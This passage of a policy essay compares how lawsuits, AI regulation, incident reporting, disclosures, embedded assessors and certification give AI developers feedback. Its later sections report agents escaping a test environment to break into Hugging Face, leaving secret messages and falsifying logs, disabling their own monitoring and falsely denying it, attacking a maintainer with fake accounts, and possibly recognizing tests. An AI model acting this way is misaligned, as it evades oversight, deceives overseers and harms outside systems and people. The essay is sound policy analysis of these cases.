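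A test set built only from lawsuits would be lopsided. The coordinated ChatGPT cases could supply plenty of conversations with people in crisis, but probably none about whether a mole might be cancerous. A developer would have to add examples from its own logs, user complaints and doctors.

The developer would also have to leave some cases out of training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to a test makes the test worse at detecting misbehavior. A developer that trained on all 16 ChatGPT cases would have none left to check the result, and holding back half would leave only eight. An anonymous collection like the anesthesiologists', with cases from many companies, would give each developer failures it had never trained on.

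## How regulation and incident reporting compare as sources of feedback

An anonymous collection of failures needs people to contribute cases, and lawsuits produce only a handful. Governments can also get information to developers by setting rules in advance and by requiring them to report what goes wrong. Either can work much faster than a lawsuit. But California's new reporting law did not apply when one company's AI agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. Outsiders know about such incidents mostly because developers chose to publish them.

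### Rules written before anyone gets hurt

A rule can reach a developer before anyone is injured. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, for example, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An engineer can build that in a day without reading any complaints, and the rule applies equally to companies nobody has sued. It's much less clear that the reminder prevents any harm. If it doesn't, every company will waste effort on it until legislators change the law.

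Experts understand few AI risks well enough to write precise rules for them, so the main laws on advanced models mostly require developers to assess risks themselves and explain what they are doing about them.

The European Union's AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers must document how they built a model and give information about it to businesses that build on it, such as the company behind the health app. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the largest risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide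 turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers. These could give a developer very precise feedback, since an official can ask why it ran one test and not another, but competitors learn nothing from a private conversation. The Commission's AI Office has also begun to use its formal powers, sending its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

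The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. An amending regulation, published on 24 July according to the law firm Cooley, moved the start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but engineers can do very little with that requirement until someone decides how to measure accuracy. Lawmakers moved faster where they knew exactly what they wanted to stop. The same regulation bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026 according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

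The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers catastrophic risks, in which a single incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

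The developer decides most of what its framework contains. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach because companies have much of the expertise and the law is meant to generate evidence for better rules later. Developers can also read one another's frameworks, much as doctors, when courts adopted a national standard of care, could look up what colleagues elsewhere did. But the state can penalize developers for breaking their promises, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

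There is little record of enforcement. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). In September, the group said that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. No court has ruled on either accusation. At a hearing in August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the news site Mission Local.

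Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would have specifically required the developer of the warfarin chatbot to make it search a conversation for medicines before answering a question about drugs.

### What companies must report

An incident report describes a failure whether or not anyone sues. The table compares three AI laws with the version of the US highway safety regulator's order on automated driving that took effect in June 2025.

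| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short statement, whether it involved internal use |
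| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same four items |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Facts and corrective measures; the code adds an analysis of causes |
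| US order on automated driving | A crash within 30 seconds of the system being on, if it causes death, hospital treatment or an airbag deployment, or hits a pedestrian or cyclist; for driverless cars, also lesser crashes with damage over $1,000 | 5 days, or monthly for the lesser crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Vehicle, software, place, speed, conditions, injuries and a narrative |

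The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. IRMI, an insurance research publisher, notes that injured people can't sue under the act.

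The rules differ most in how much a developer has to explain about an incident. The two American states require little more than a paragraph. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, calls for a description of the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm, the safeguards that failed and any related near misses.

A company learns little from filing an incident report, though it must at least look for a cause if it has to explain one. Other developers can learn from the explanation if the government shares it, but California will share little. The state exempts the reports from public records requests, and the annual summaries it must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymized, aggregated information.

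Reporting laws wouldn't easily reveal the woman's bleeding, because it doesn't show in the developer's logs. California also lets members of the public report incidents, but her injury doesn't meet the state's definition, so her doctor couldn't report it. The EU's definition includes serious harm to one person's health and might cover her injury, but the developer would have to find out about it first.

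### The intrusion that didn't count

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. On August 10 a California official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why it probably didn't. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories. Three of the categories require actual injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and only if the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Someone has to decide whether these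 conditions are met before knowing whether a report is due, but officials can't decide that without the report. Under the same definition, if outsiders stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft if it led to no injury or catastrophe.

About two weeks after the hearing, the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the Hugging Face case. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. These findings make the argument for deception much stronger than it looked in July.

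OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to prepare new AI safety plans (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a report whenever an incident is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, even if nobody was hurt. This would cover many more incidents, but officials would also receive more reports about events that turn out not to matter.

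The EU's reporting threshold is unclear too. According to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), OpenAI filed one serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed the company had filed no formal report on a different incident, known as RubyGems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews article, says the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had entered outside systems. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

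### Crashes, near misses and cyberattacks

Car crashes are far easier to define than deception by an AI system, which makes them easier for companies to report. The highway regulator's reporting order has produced a public record of thousands of crashes.

Incident reporting has to be honest to be useful as feedback. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging, which engineers at other robotaxi companies would have needed to know about. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change what the software does after a collision, and agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports.

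Crash reports also leave out times when a car nearly hit someone. Aviation has collected reports of near misses for fifty years. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from a different airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

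NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 to pass on safety warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions, and they remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although this protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes.

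Incident reporting can collect information about near misses, which lawsuits can't do because nobody has an injury to sue over. It also gives the person who made the mistake a reason to explain it rather than defend it. An engineer at the health app could report that the chatbot had ignored a user's warfarin when advising her about ibuprofen, even if she hadn't taken any. Other developers could then test for the same fault.

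Voluntary reports can't measure how often something happens. Suppose pilots misread an instruction 1,000 times in a year and report 10% of those mistakes, or 100. If they file 150 reports the next year, they may have made 1,500 mistakes, or they may have made 1,000 again and reported 15%. NASA warns people not to calculate rates from its database of voluntary reports for this reason. An AI developer could instead count its system's failures in its own logs.

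The United States has been slower to collect reports of cyberattacks. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires organizations such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These duties begin only when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in 2024 that would cover an estimated 316,000 organizations, then missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. Schwarcz and Wolff think such reporting could have started twenty years ago if officials hadn't expected insurers to collect the data.

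### What developers disclosed in 2026

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A lawsuit is unlikely to produce that much information in a few months.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government might have learned of the breach months earlier under a 72-hour reporting rule that covered such incidents, provided OpenAI had itself noticed the breach.

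Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases they left out of their disclosures. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident the company hadn't disclosed, which involved a German website. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. After OpenAI's disclosures, California's attorney general opened an investigation and the EU asked questions, which other developers will have noticed.

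Some of the disclosures were very informative about causes. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. An engineer can correct the configuration quickly, but teaching a model to stop when a supposed simulation starts to look real requires training, and training against known cases often fails to carry over to new ones.

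In July, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario with changes, as a developer could do with the warfarin conversation. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Better information about the target therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the incident. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become more careful or only better at recognizing a test.

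Both investigators had a stake in the results. Anthropic was judging its own models, and the institute had run its test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Both still published findings that embarrassed them, with far more detail about causes than any of the lawsuits has produced.

But a detailed record doesn't always reveal a cause. In two other cases, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

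### Outsiders working inside the companies

METR and Redwood Research accepted tight limits when they investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. They examined only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, two of the questions another developer or a court would most want answered.

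Some outsiders now have more lasting access. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

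An assessor inside a company can find a fault before it hurts anyone and ask the engineers about it the same day. Assessors may also investigate problems the company would rather avoid, which addresses part of Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages investigation. But these arrangements are only weeks old, and the companies entered them voluntarily. A handful of assessors will probably concentrate on the most serious risks and miss problems like a chatbot's failure to account for blood thinners.

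### When a report ends up in court

A company that publishes an incident report gives future plaintiffs a description of what it did wrong. The advocacy groups that sued five companies over rogue agents have drawn on such disclosures through news stories. After cyberattacks, lawyers keep some facts out of written reports for fear of litigation, and AI developers' lawyers could easily do the same. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from seeking the company's copy in discovery.

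Congress gave companies more protection in the cyber reporting law. Plaintiffs can't obtain a company's report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, through discovery or use them as evidence. They can still obtain the logs and emails behind the report, so a company can't hide a fact by reporting it. This seems a reasonable compromise for AI as well, though a victim could lose the clearest account of what happened to her. It's also uncertain how much such protection encourages candor. Pilots have sent NASA more than two million reports, but doctors report few errors even in New Zealand, where they have much less reason to fear lawsuits.

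Reporting duties can discourage investigation too. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that has to report only what its risk assessments uncover has a reason to skip them or do them badly if no law sets minimum requirements for them. They would set those requirements and let companies combine and anonymize some reports.

Insurers could use the reported data to set more informative premiums. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymized database modeled on NASA's. Insurers would also need to know how much people use each system, because 50 failures in a million conversations should lead to a much higher premium than 50 in a billion. The highway regulator's crash data lacks this kind of information because the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drove.

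Regulation also gives courts a standard for judging a developer's conduct. American courts often treat violating a safety statute as negligence in itself, while compliance helps a defendant but usually doesn't settle the case. SB 53 leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, so if a developer publishes a framework and then ignores it, a plaintiff can argue that the company failed to take precautions it had itself considered necessary. This makes liability and regulation more useful together as feedback, although Shavell's case for combining them didn't depend on it.

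### Certificates and who pays for them

Some lawmakers want private organizations to check developers' safety. A 2026 Connecticut law creates a pilot program in which the state can approve up to five such organizations. According to Weil, a certificate from one of them will help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from tort claims failed.

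A certifier can examine a system before it hurts anyone and could tell the developer exactly which tests the system failed, but the certificate shows only that the developer passed.

Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. He compares the certifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because they competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. Supporters answer that the government could revoke the license of any certifier that was too lenient. Weil replies that officials would need the expertise to question the certifier's technical judgments, and their lack of that expertise was the reason for using private certifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose their embedded assessors, so the objection partly applies to those assessors, although the assessors' right to publish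 makes leniency easier to spot.

The history of Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products, gives some reason to think certification could work for AI. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they lost money when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks certification still works because the people who buy a product are mostly the ones it could injure, so they want rigorous tests. By that reasoning, certification should work better for chatbots that give users medical advice than for agents that might attack a stranger's computer. Users would still need to know whether a chatbot's certificate covered questions about medicines.

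Weil also argues that a liability shield would give developers a reason to do only what earns the certificate. Connecticut's partial protection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### The instruments side by side

Most of the ratings in this table are judgments, since nobody has measured all of these instruments in the same way.

| Instrument | Lag | Specificity | Coverage | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
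| Complaint and case record | Weeks or months for the complaint, often years for discovery | High for one case | Very low, since few victims sue | Low at first, better once both sides have tested the evidence |
| Court judgment | Years | Usually a general standard | Very low, since most cases settle | Fairly good, though courts struggle with technical questions |
| Damages and settlements | Months to years | Very low | Low | Moderate: some blameless defendants pay and some careless ones don't |
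| Insurance premium | A year or more | Very low, unless the insurer prices particular tests or safeguards | Insured losses only | Averages out odd verdicts but gives small records little weight |
| Direct regulation | None if the rule comes first, but years to write or correct | High for a named precaution, low when developers write their own plans | Every company the law covers | Depends on how well lawmakers understood the risk |
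| Mandatory incident reports | Days or weeks after discovery | High under the EU's code, low in California and New York | Only incidents above the threshold | Depends on the company's honesty and early understanding |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Days or weeks | High, often including why the mistake happened | Reaches events without victims, but only those people choose to report | Mostly unverified, and useless for calculating rates |
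| Voluntary disclosure | Weeks to months in 2026 | Sometimes very high | Unknown, because the company chooses | Often good on causes, but companies investigate themselves |
| Embedded assessors | Potentially days | High | A few companies, within an agreed scope | Probably good if the assessors stay independent |
| Certification | None if the audit precedes release | High in the audit, low in the certificate | Developers that take part | Doubtful where developers choose and pay the certifier |
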